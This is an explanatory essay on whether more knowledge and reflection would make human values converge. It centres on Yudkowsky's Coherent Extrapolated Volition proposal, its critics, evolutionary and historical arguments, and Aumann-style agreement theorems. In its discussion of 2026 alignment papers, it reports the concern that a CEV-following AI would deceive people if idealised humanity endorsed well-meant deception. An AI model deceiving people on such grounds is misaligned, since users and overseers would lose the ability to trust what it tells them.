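# Whether knowing more and thinking faster makes human values converge

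## What does it mean to say that reflection would bring human values together?

People disagree about how harshly to punish criminals, what humans owe to animals, and how far religion should shape public life. Some disagreements come from mistakes. Two parents who disagree about a vaccine may want the same thing for their children and differ only about what the vaccine does, in which case learning the facts would end the disagreement. If much moral disagreement is like this, people who knew more and reasoned better would come to want much the same things. This is usually called convergence, meaning that the differences between people's values shrink as they learn and reflect.

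The idea matters in practice because of two proposals. One is to have a very powerful AI act on what people would want after ideal reflection. The other is to make some humans much more intelligent and let them make decisions for everyone. Both look much safer if reflection brings people's values together than if it drives them apart.

### The 2004 proposal

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, should do once its builders could choose its goal. He did not trust himself or any other programmer to write down the right moral principles, so he looked for a way to refer the question back to humanity.

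Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing what people decide from what they want. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, because Fred would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box B Fred's volition. Extrapolating a volition means working out what a person would want under better conditions, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does this for all of humankind. The AI would look for what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

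The diamond example illustrates knowing more, and a second example illustrates thinking faster. Someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see and prefer a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. "Thinking faster" also covers thinking better, with more neurons or more computing power.

Becoming more the person one wishes to be is a different sort of change. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. An AI able to inspect Fred's mind finds that this is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he hated less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

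The definition includes growing up farther together because people do not form their values alone. The AI therefore has to predict how people would talk to and influence one another, not just what each would decide in isolation, partly for realism and partly because company can make people nicer. It may decline to extrapolate some influences, such as the search for the most appealing trash television. The definition also allows the AI to act only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere".

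### When the AI acts, waits or stops

Yudkowsky describes how far a set of wishes coheres with three quantities, which he admits are makeshift. Spread is unpredictability. Fred's volition is spread out if the best possible forecast gives him a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who has it. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance volition once he heard the explanation. He would need long education and argument to understand a medium-distance one, after which it would seem obvious. A long-distance one would be incomprehensible to him.

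Coherence then means strong agreement among many people, with little spread or muddle in their volitions on the matter and no strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Wishes to prevent something also carry more weight than wishes to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

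The AI therefore acts where volitions cohere, and it needs more agreement the more narrowly it steers the future. If the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the AI keeps the options open and waits. If spread and muddle are too great for any answer, it must not guess. A young AI instead leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

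Yudkowsky revised part of this scheme before he published it. His first draft treated CEV both as an arrangement for people to live under, at least while humanity grew up, and as a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement people want. Two days later he separated these purposes and judged the design by the second. Requiring wide agreement at every step might then make it too hard to replace whatever the programmers had got wrong, so he demoted the rules about coherence and influence to optional features of a later arrangement and left them in the text as work in progress. The rules are still good evidence of what he meant by coherence, though a finished design might not have included them.

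### Partial agreement

Critics often describe CEV as a bet that all reasonable people would end up agreeing. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) say that much work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue acceptable goals) assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This axiom states that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They give the 2004 essay as their example.

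In the essay, Yudkowsky says that his procedure, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), does not force individual volitions to cohere, and that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent at all. He would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try one other order of steps, but if wishes still fail to cohere, it should give up. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is a grand unifying theory of morality that everyone would find. He also does not require unanimity. In one illustration, the AI is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition after extrapolation, and that might be enough to choose what comes after CEV. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) also warns against picturing complete agreement on every issue, and points out that people in existing societies hold different preferences without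 conflict.

Leibo and colleagues' second objection is that CEV gives the wishes of idealised people precedence over those of actual people, and treats much present disagreement as error to be filtered out. This objection still applies after the correction, because it doesn't depend on how much the idealised people would agree about.

Yudkowsky makes the limit explicit in a later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that he and others last updated in August 2023. The AI would act only to the extent that most existing people, after extrapolation, would predictably want the same things. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, the stock example of what a badly designed AI might make of the world, but never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If an extrapolation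 found no agreement even about the paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect the method before he suspected humanity, because he thinks a definition of helping people must be bad if it implies that nobody can help starving people by feeding them.

That reply is persuasive about paperclips but much less so about the many questions between paperclips and pizza. For example, whether to allow the creation of minds that suffer is not a matter of taste, and extrapolated people might well disagree about it. The reply also creates a risk, since a designer who rejects every method that yields no agreement will eventually find one that yields agreement by accident. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger and says that after a dozen attempts, the definition that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

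People could also agree on something dreadful. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky asks what follows if only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation. The other 80% might vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power do as they please with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The 80% lose nothing under this rule, so it passes. They might even vote to strip the 20% of their say. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to let the programmers adjust the procedure to prevent it, because he thinks programmers who adjust it until they like the answer have taken over the world. They may only switch it off, or let a single appointed judge look at the result and stop it, and then try again at most a couple of times.

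The restatement raises the selfish share to 90% and adds a check. The AI also extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and lets them accept or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This protects the minority only if the contributors' extrapolated wishes agree with one another and are decent, so it moves part of the question about convergence from humanity to a smaller group.

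### Four different claims

The word "converge" covers at least four claims, which causes much of the confusion. People who learned and reflected might come to share factual beliefs. They might also come to share final values, the things they want for their own sake. Those shared values might be correct, and people might be moved to act on them. No claim in this list guarantees the next, but the axiom that Leibo and colleagues describe combines the first three in a single sentence.

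The gap between facts and final values is the easiest to overlook because the best-known examples mostly involve instrumental values, which are things a person wants as a means to something else. Fred wants box A only because he wants the diamond, and whoever wants the banana wants the ropes and sticks only to get it. Learning and thinking change what these people ask for, but not their desire for the diamond or the banana. The extrapolation reaches a desire that looks final only in the case of Fred and Steve, and it does so because Fred wishes to be free of hatred. If someone hated Steve and was content to do so, the AI would have no such wish to act on. So when a person drops an opinion after learning a fact, they may have changed only what they want as a means.

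People who share the same final values can still have conflicting wishes. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world. If everyone were like Dennis, they would all have the same values but would fight permanently over who owned the world. This is why the definition requires that people's wishes not interfere with one another.

Asking whether the values people converge on are correct raises an old dispute about what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. A realist can explain convergence as people discovering the truth, as chemists discovered the composition of water, but realism does not guarantee that everyone will discover it. An anti-realist can also expect convergence, because members of one species share a psychology, but cannot say that the resulting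 values are correct independently of people's attitudes. The world with 80% selfish people shows that convergence and correctness are separate questions, because values there converge a great deal and a realist may still call the values they converge on wrong.

It is hard to say whether Yudkowsky himself is a moral realist. When one correspondent worried that CEV might let a majority override rights, he attributed the worry to a belief that some things are wrong "regardless of what anyone thinks of them". He answered that an AI has nowhere to learn of such rights except human minds. A realist could accept this, because it concerns only how an AI could find out about rights. In his restatement, Yudkowsky goes further and holds that a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealised version of that person would want, with all the facts, all the arguments and perfect self-knowledge.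 Murder would not become right if people began to want it, which sounds like realism. But the standard comes from the speaker's own mind, and he thinks it unlikely that every human has the same one. On this view, two people could reflect perfectly, disagree, and both be correct about the question each was asking.

Fred also shows that a moral belief may not move someone to act on it. Before any extrapolation, he already believes that hatred is no reason to kill, but he plans the killing anyway. A person may see what is right and not care about it, or care and fail to do it.

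### Agreeing on a procedure

People can also agree on how to settle a question while expecting opposite answers, which can be mistaken for convergence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence. They keep all of al-Qaeda's morals but fear ruining the future of Islam through some error they cannot see. One of them suggests asking what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in the same position, and then following it themselves. He would never follow advice to implement the Qur'an. The only advice he might take is advice he would also want them to take: do not trust your present self, extrapolate, and include all the world.

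The programmers can accept this because they believe that people who knew more would convert to Islam. Only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they ask for the extrapolation to run to medium distance, far enough for everyone else to convert. Yudkowsky accepts the same procedure without expecting that result. He hopes that the programmers do not find out beforehand that everyone ends up an atheist, in case they are tempted to interfere. The two sides agree on what to compute, but at least one is wrong about the result. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) misdescribes the story as one in which they discover that they share a single extrapolated volition.

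The restatement offers a comparison from physics, in which two scientists put the mass of the electron at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ and 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would let an AI adopt the other's figure, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy neither, but both can agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to CEV, because both scientists are asking about the same electron, whereas Yudkowsky doubts that all humans are asking the same moral question. He also remarks that such agreements are easier to reach before the answer is known. An agreement that depends on the parties not knowing the outcome may not last once they learn it.

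### Who needs convergence, and how much

CEV needs most extrapolated people's wants to overlap on matters serious enough to justify an AI's intervention, but not on everything. It can begin before anyone settles whether moral realism is true. Weakness of will is hardly a problem, since the AI does the acting, but indifference is, because an extrapolated person who saw the right answer and did not care about it would add nothing in its favour.

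How much disagreement CEV could stand depends heavily on how the AI combines people's wishes. The restatement describes a model in which delegates for different wishes bargain, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if talks fail. The critic Thomas Cederborg observed that this gives great power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and 1% of people would choose hell for everyone else. A 1% risk of −100 cancels a certain gain of +1, so the 99% would give up almost anything to avoid the lottery. Even 99% agreement would therefore not be enough under this rule. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and gave up the lottery as a starting point.

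Plans to hand decisions to people with enhanced minds make stronger assumptions, because no machine consults the extrapolated wishes of everyone else. The final values of these few people must either match everyone else's or be correct, and they must act on those values even when power makes it easy not to. In 2004, Yudkowsky rejected a similar idea from a correspondent, who suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective one. He replied that programmers who choose the wise by their own criteria are "taking over the world by proxy". If the best people are not good enough as they are, someone has to extrapolate them further, and then there is no obvious reason to leave anyone out.

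Several 2026 alignment papers do not rely on convergence. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They name CEV as a forerunner but do not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Their target is a messier collection of people and institutions with many goals. This position is not fully independent of the 2025 attack on the "axiom", because Krier co-wrote both papers and they share the same four design principles. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that one moderate answer can hide clusters of judgement that rest on incompatible values, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) denies that human values define a unique and static target. A defender of CEV can accept much of this, because people's current values are only the starting point for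 extrapolation.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to CEV for another reason. They argue that it makes human wanting, however refined, the final authority, and that nobody can use it before solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They do not argue that idealised people would disagree. They would train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave room for different values within those limits. They argue that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed, "an objectivity of means, not of ends". This is convergence on instrumental values, and it could hold between people whose final values never converged. They add that honesty is the less secure part of it, because if idealised humanity came to endorse some well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would deceive.

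## Why might better-informed people come to want the same things?

People with very different goals can agree that honesty is useful, but it takes a further argument to show that they would end up with the same goals. Defenders of convergence have offered four: moral disagreement rests on factual mistakes, humans share an evolved psychology, being rational requires agreement, and agreement has grown over time.

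### Mistakes about facts

If most moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes, as the parents' dispute about a vaccine does, better-informed people will mostly agree. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a man called Bob who thinks abortion is wrong, and lists ways Bob could be mistaken by his own standards. Bob may think that foetuses are aware of the outside world. He may be confused about consciousness, and so define a person in a way he would otherwise reject. He may have disowned his Christian upbringing but still be influenced by it without noticing. Or he may believe that God decides what is right and has forbidden abortion. Yudkowsky says that correcting Bob's belief about foetuses might change only what he wants as a means to something else, but that clearing up his confusion about consciousness would change what he says matters for its own sake.

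Religion is a hard test for this argument. A Catholic's ideal world looks nothing like that of a hedonistic utilitarian, who wants as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A defender of CEV can answer that their extrapolated values might still agree. On this view, Catholicism is false, and a person can keep believing it only by avoiding certain true and fairly simple thoughts, which an extrapolated Catholic would have had. The hedonist might also give up hedonism on reflection. A Catholic could use the same reasoning to predict that extrapolated hedonists will convert. Either way, the two would move closer together, as long as extrapolation can settle whether Catholicism is true.

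But correcting a belief changes only the values that depend on it. Someone who opposes euthanasia solely because God forbids it will drop the objection if they lose their faith. Someone who was raised Catholic and now simply holds that human life is sacred may keep objecting, because their view no longer depends on a belief about God. Even Bob's upbringing counts as a source of error only because Bob rejects its influence. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader who avoided steak because cows can plausibly feel pain and fear death asked whether brain scans or experiments could bring them into agreement with people who eat it. Another reader accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. The argument from factual error works only if such disagreements are rare, and it gives no reason to think they are.

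### A shared evolved mind

Once people agree on the facts, how much they still disagree depends on how similar their minds are. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that evolution has made human minds very similar. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or an emotion, needs many genes that work together. If an adaptation needs six genes and 10% of the population carries each one, the chance that any individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so natural selection would almost never have a working version to favour. Complex adaptations therefore evolve one gene at a time, and a gene that depends on another gives little advantage until nearly everyone has the other.

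Sexual reproduction also prevents two complex designs from coexisting for long, because children would usually inherit a scrambled mixture of both. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky allows only one exception, differences between the sexes, because selection may favour different things in each. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides give a scholarly version of this argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They accept that substantial genetic variation makes every human biochemically unique, but hold that all humans have the same complex psychological adaptations.

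The argument for convergence also needs the premise that people make moral judgements with this shared machinery. The same facts and arguments should then lead them to similar answers. In Yudkowsky's example, three people find a pie, and the idea of giving each of them a third will occur to them and to anyone who hears about it.

Yudkowsky interprets ordinary moral argument in the same way. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, each expects that most humans would agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments. If their standards were fundamentally different, Bob and Sally would be wrong to think they were discussing the same question. Yudkowsky considers it extreme to say that a fellow human has such different standards, and would reserve that claim for something like a machine that only wants paperclips. He thinks even a psychopath shares a moral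 standard with other people if, when fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that cured the condition.

Some readers challenged the biology. One pointed out that a gene can spread when only 20% of the population carries the gene it depends on, provided it does no harm in everyone else. Selection for it is then five times weaker, but may still be strong enough. Another reader suggested that different personality types persist because selection can preserve several variants of a trait if each does best when it is rare. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) makes a similar reply, based on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They grant that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but argue that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

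Even if Yudkowsky is right about the biology, shared machinery is weak evidence for shared values, because the same emotion can be stronger in one person than in another. Everyone may feel both compassion and anger at cheats, but someone who feels slightly more compassion will want lighter sentences for thieves, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Small differences like this matter most on questions where the considerations on each side are nearly balanced, and people tend to argue about those questions. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. People differ in whom they desire without anyone being mistaken, and some differences in values may be similar.

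The evolutionary argument is therefore a good reason to expect human values to be close together compared with the values of all possible minds. That is probably enough for people to agree about whether to turn the universe into paperclips, but the argument is much weaker evidence that they would agree about abortion or eating steak.

### Agreement as a demand of reason

Some philosophers have tried to derive agreement from the idea of an ideal judge or a fully rational person. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed moral claims as claims about how any ideal observer would react. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or picture everything, has no personal interest in the matter, is dispassionate, is consistent, and is normal in all other respects. Firth limited the observer's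 knowledge to nonmoral facts because defining "right" by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right would be circular.

Firth's definition builds in some of the agreement, though no particular moral conclusion. It excludes personal interests, so ideal observers cannot disagree in the way two parents might about whose child should get the last place in a lifeboat. It also requires observers to be normal, which excludes anyone with very unusual emotions. Whether the remaining observers would react in the same way depends on how similar normal people are, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to establish. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as one on which people who disagree about morality really do contradict each other. This is a merit of the theory, but people can contradict each other about how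 ideal observers would react even if those observers would not all react alike.

Michael Smith made the more ambitious claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational agents would share the same desires. He thought a desire that someone merely happens to have is too arbitrary to justify an action. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains that Smith's fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. This includes imagining the options properly, choosing effective means, being free of depression and apathy, and trying to make one's desires coherent. Smith made his claim even though none of these conditions specifies what the person must want.

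Smith also gave an argument that fully rational agents really would agree. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, restates it in roughly these steps:

1. A rational person's desires follow their beliefs about what is worth wanting.
2. Argument brings rational people's beliefs about what is worth wanting closer together.
3. So as people become fully rational, they come to have the same desires.

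Learning more will not make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, but Smith argues that people can still agree about reasons if their tastes count as part of their circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there. Sobel accepts this for ice cream but points out that people don't treat all their preferences this way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy it. This makes his dislike of spinach a taste and his opposition to cruelty an ideal. For Smith's agreement to be complete, rational people would have to agree on which preferences are ideals and then share the same ideals, including personal ones that have little to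 do with morality, such as wanting to dress fashionably whether or not one cares about it at the time.

Even complete agreement of this kind would not guarantee peace. If two people each want the larger slice of cake for themselves, Smith counts them as having the same desire. By the same standard, people like Yudkowsky's Dennis, who each want to own everything, would share a value. Parents' special reasons to care for their own children raise a related difficulty. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024) argues that Smith's claim about convergence needs rethinking to make room for these reasons.

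Smith's claim also covers every possible agent. If all actual people happened to want only pleasure, he would still call that arbitrary, since people in another possible world might all want something else. CEV depends on a much weaker claim, because it extrapolates only human values. An alien that reasoned perfectly and cared only about paperclips would refute Smith's claim without affecting CEV.

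Sobel thinks the demand for convergence has absurd results. On Smith's original view, a woman who deliberated perfectly would have no reason to avoid pain if she then learned that other rational agents had ended up with different desires. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* objects to Smith's requirement of unanimity, using Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to spare his victims. Smith had accused such people of intellectual arrogance, but a criminal can listen respectfully to everyone's arguments and still want the money.

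Thirty years later, Smith called his own defence of convergence "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named in a play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfactory grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, wanting the greatest total welfare, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, for whom morality rests on principles people could justify to one another. Smith could say that one of them reasoned badly only if he knew which premises deserve belief. He could not appeal to moral truth to decide this, because agreement among ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that moral truth exists.

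Smith now defends a more limited convergence. He describes an agent as something that forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them. Agents can be better or worse at this, as parasites can be better or worse at living off their hosts. An ideal agent does what it has reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances changed. But other agents may interfere, and the agent's own later desires may undo its earlier plans. Smith concludes that ideal agents must want everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities. On his view, all ideal agents share these desires because having them is "part of what makes them ideal".

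Smith's argument makes values converge by definition, although he gives a reason for choosing the definition. It also no longer predicts how a person's values would change if they learned more and thought faster. A brilliant and perfectly coherent tyrant would fall short of Smith's ideal, but the argument gives no reason to think greater intelligence would make the tyrant want to help people. Power can also protect an agent from interference. Smith answers that a dominant agent might lose that power, so its success is fragile, but some agents could reasonably accept that risk.

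In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claims that people would have similar beliefs about what people have reason to do and want if they knew all the relevant nonmoral facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. Self-interest and wishful thinking are plausible examples of such influences, and investigators could look for them without first knowing who is right. But if the only sign of distortion is that someone continues to disagree, no disagreement could count against the claim, and it would give no information about real people. Shared beliefs also might not lead to shared motivation, since a person might accept Parfit's conclusions and not act on them.

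### Agreement in history

Smith also appealed to history. People once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy as stubbornly as they now disagree about other things, and moral argument helped end many of those disputes. He thought the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths that are far from obvious. If so, continued argument should bring more agreement.

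In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) develops this into a case for moral realism. He uses "liberalism" to mean recognising people's moral equality, respecting their dignity and opposing unwarranted coercion and violence. He argues that values have been moving towards liberalism for millennia, and faster in the last two centuries, on questions as different as war, torture, slavery and voting rights. He thinks the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people come to see this as they overcome their biases.

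Even if the trend is real, it supports convergence through reflection only if reflection caused it. Sobel doubts that it did, because much of the moral argument that produced agreement contained errors, addressed people who were in no position to object, or persuaded for reasons other than its quality. Many of the people arguing also shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, so they had less to disagree about. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of accurate facts and sound reasoning. Sobel also notes that Smith sympathised with Parfit's 1984 remark that non-religious ethics is very young and that nobody can yet predict whether it will reach agreement. If Parfit is right, centuries of agreement that relied on religious authority are poor evidence of what secular reasoning would produce.

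Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes several ways in which people come to agree without good arguments. One is conformity. In a 1936 experiment, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had people in a dark room watch a spot of light that seemed to move. Their first judgements of its movement differed widely, but became more alike when they had to describe it to a group. Another is political pressure. Non-Muslims living under Islamic rule from the 7th century onwards paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and their descendants could grow up sincerely holding the new values. Wealth can be just as effective. Between the 8th and 12th centuries, Scandinavian nobles had reason to adopt Christianity because the Christians they met were so rich. Global trade and advertising have also led people across the world to buy the same phones and shoes, though nobody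 takes this as evidence that those are the correct ones to want.

Defenders of the historical argument reply that conformity might explain one country's change of mind, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if many separate pressures had moved so many societies in the same direction on so many issues. Hassan answers that a single process could produce the whole pattern even if there are no moral truths. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, for example, has proposed that norms survive better when they fit human emotions. Norms against cruelty might then spread because nearly everyone finds suffering upsetting. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that anti-realism explains the history better than Huemer's realism does.

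Hassan believes that the mere possibility of such rival explanations defeats the historical argument. But Huemer claims only that his explanation is the best one, so a rival must be at least as good to defeat his argument. Nichols himself says there are too many plausible accounts of where moral norms come from and too little historical evidence to choose between them. The history therefore does not settle why people came to agree, and surveys of current values are needed to show whether the trend continues.

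For CEV, why people agree matters more than whether moral realism is true. People who agreed only out of fear might stop agreeing once they could think freely. If norms spread because they suit shared human emotions, agreement on them might well survive extrapolation even though no moral truth explains it. Conformity is harder to classify, since CEV deliberately includes people's influence on one another.

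### Convergence without moral realism

The convergent morality thesis is the prediction that more than a tiny fraction of possible minds, including human ones, would have approximately the same extrapolated volitions. It does not assume that any moral claim is true independently of what people think. The evidence for it comes mainly from how people already reflect. They often reach conclusions that their earlier selves would have found persuasive, and they tend to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought about a question for a long time. Both tendencies seem stronger in morality than in art.

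This evidence shows that people share some assumptions and methods of argument, but the overlap may be too small to bring them to full agreement. Some of the overlap may also come from conformity, and people tend to compare themselves with others from similar cultures. Even creatures with nothing important in common can arrive at some of the same rules. A society that ultimately valued only paperclips and another that valued only staples would probably both forbid theft, because a society without theft produces more of either. They would agree on some instrumental values but still want to fill the world with different things.

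The thesis's proponent gives it a probability of about 75% but admits that this number is not robust. The more detailed estimates are less certain. They assume that the purpose of producing more humans did much to shape human morality, but that morality has since outgrown it. Assuming this, the proponent gives a 45% chance that reflection would lead humans and some alien minds to the same values, 15% that it would lead many humans but not aliens to the same values, and 40% that each human would end up with significantly different values.

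The thesis also allows for a less direct route, in which minds that never communicate work out what the others want and settle on a common aim as a kind of bargain. One critic objected that this is compromise, not convergence. People who agree to split a pie may each still want all of it, and the agreement lasts only while each has something to gain from it.

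## Must ideal reasoners agree, and does that extend to values?

Probability theory seems to offer deeper agreement than compromise does. A theorem from 1976 shows that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly hold different beliefs, even if they have seen different evidence. If the theorem also covered values, it would be a very strong argument for convergence, because it doesn't depend on history or human biology.

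### Aumann's theorem

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which is a set of credences covering every possible state of the world. When the reasoner learns something, they drop the states it rules out and scale up their credences in the rest proportionally to get their posterior credences.

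In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two such reasoners have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Both conditions are demanding. A common prior means the two would have the same credences about everything if they had the same information. Common knowledge means both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Aumann says that two people who tell each other their posteriors and trust each other have this common knowledge.

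He also gives a small example where people know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Four states are equally likely, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. Ana can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Ben can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Ana's credence in the event is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Ana knows Ben's credence, since it would also be 1/3 in state 2, and Ben knows Ana's, since it is 1/2 in every state. But Ben cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Ana would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. Ben therefore does not know that Ana knows his credence, so the theorem doesn't apply.

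The proof groups the states a person cannot tell apart into cells, so {1, 2} is one of Ana's cells. Let S be the smallest set of states that is commonly known to contain the true state. S divides exactly into Ana's cells, and also into Ben's. If it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior is q, it must be q in every one of her cells inside S. The event then has a share q of the probability in each of those cells, and so in S as a whole. By the same reasoning, if it is common knowledge that Ben's posterior is r, the event has a share r of the probability in S. Ana and Ben have the same prior and S is the same set for both, so q = r. Similarly, if a third of the children in every class at a school are left-handed, then a third of the school is left-handed, and nobody could sort the same children into sports teams that were each half left-handed.

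### How announcements produce agreement

Aumann's theorem applies to people whose posteriors are already common knowledge. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis described how two people could reach this common knowledge by taking turns announcing their credences. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced something else. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates their proof that if the number of states is finite, the exchange always ends in agreement.

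Their example has nine equally likely states, and the event happens in states 3 and 4. Ana's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Ben's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1.

| Announcement | States it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ana: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
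| Ben: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Ana announces 1/3 twice, but Ben learns something different each time. Her first announcement fits both {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, because exactly one of the three states in each cell belongs to the event. By her second turn, Ben's announcement of 1/2 has shown that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If it were 4, she would now be certain of the event. When she repeats 1/3, Ben rules out state 4 and lowers his credence from 1/2 to 1/3. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), such exchanges always take fewer steps than the number of Ana's cells plus the number of Ben's, which here is six.

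Each uses the other's stated probability as a clue to what the other has seen, rather than splitting the difference. They can still be badly informed when they agree. In this example, both settle on a probability of 1/3 for an event that does not happen. A review of the 1982 paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives a starker case, in which two people each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the results match. Each has a credence of 1/6 whatever they rolled, so the other learns nothing from hearing it. They agree on 1/6 from the start, although if either named the number on their die, the other would know whether the rolls match.

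### How long agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two people with a shared prior who take turns announcing their credences can, with high probability, come close to agreement in a limited number of messages, however much they know. They need at most 1/(δε²) messages, where ε is the largest gap between their credences that still counts as agreement and δ is the probability, according to the shared prior, that the gap is larger than that. To agree to within 1/4 with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages, and to agree to within 0.1 with probability 0.9, at most 1,000. Aaronson had set out to show that people may still disagree because the conversation would take longer than a lifetime, but proved nearly the opposite.

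Aaronson's proof tracks the average squared credence over all the states the prior allows. As people learn more, their credences tend to move towards 0 or 1, which raises this average. While the two still disagree too much, each message raises it by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves similar limits for a conversation between a human and an AI model, if both are perfect Bayesians. In one of its settings, the limit is 3/(2εδ) + 1 rounds.

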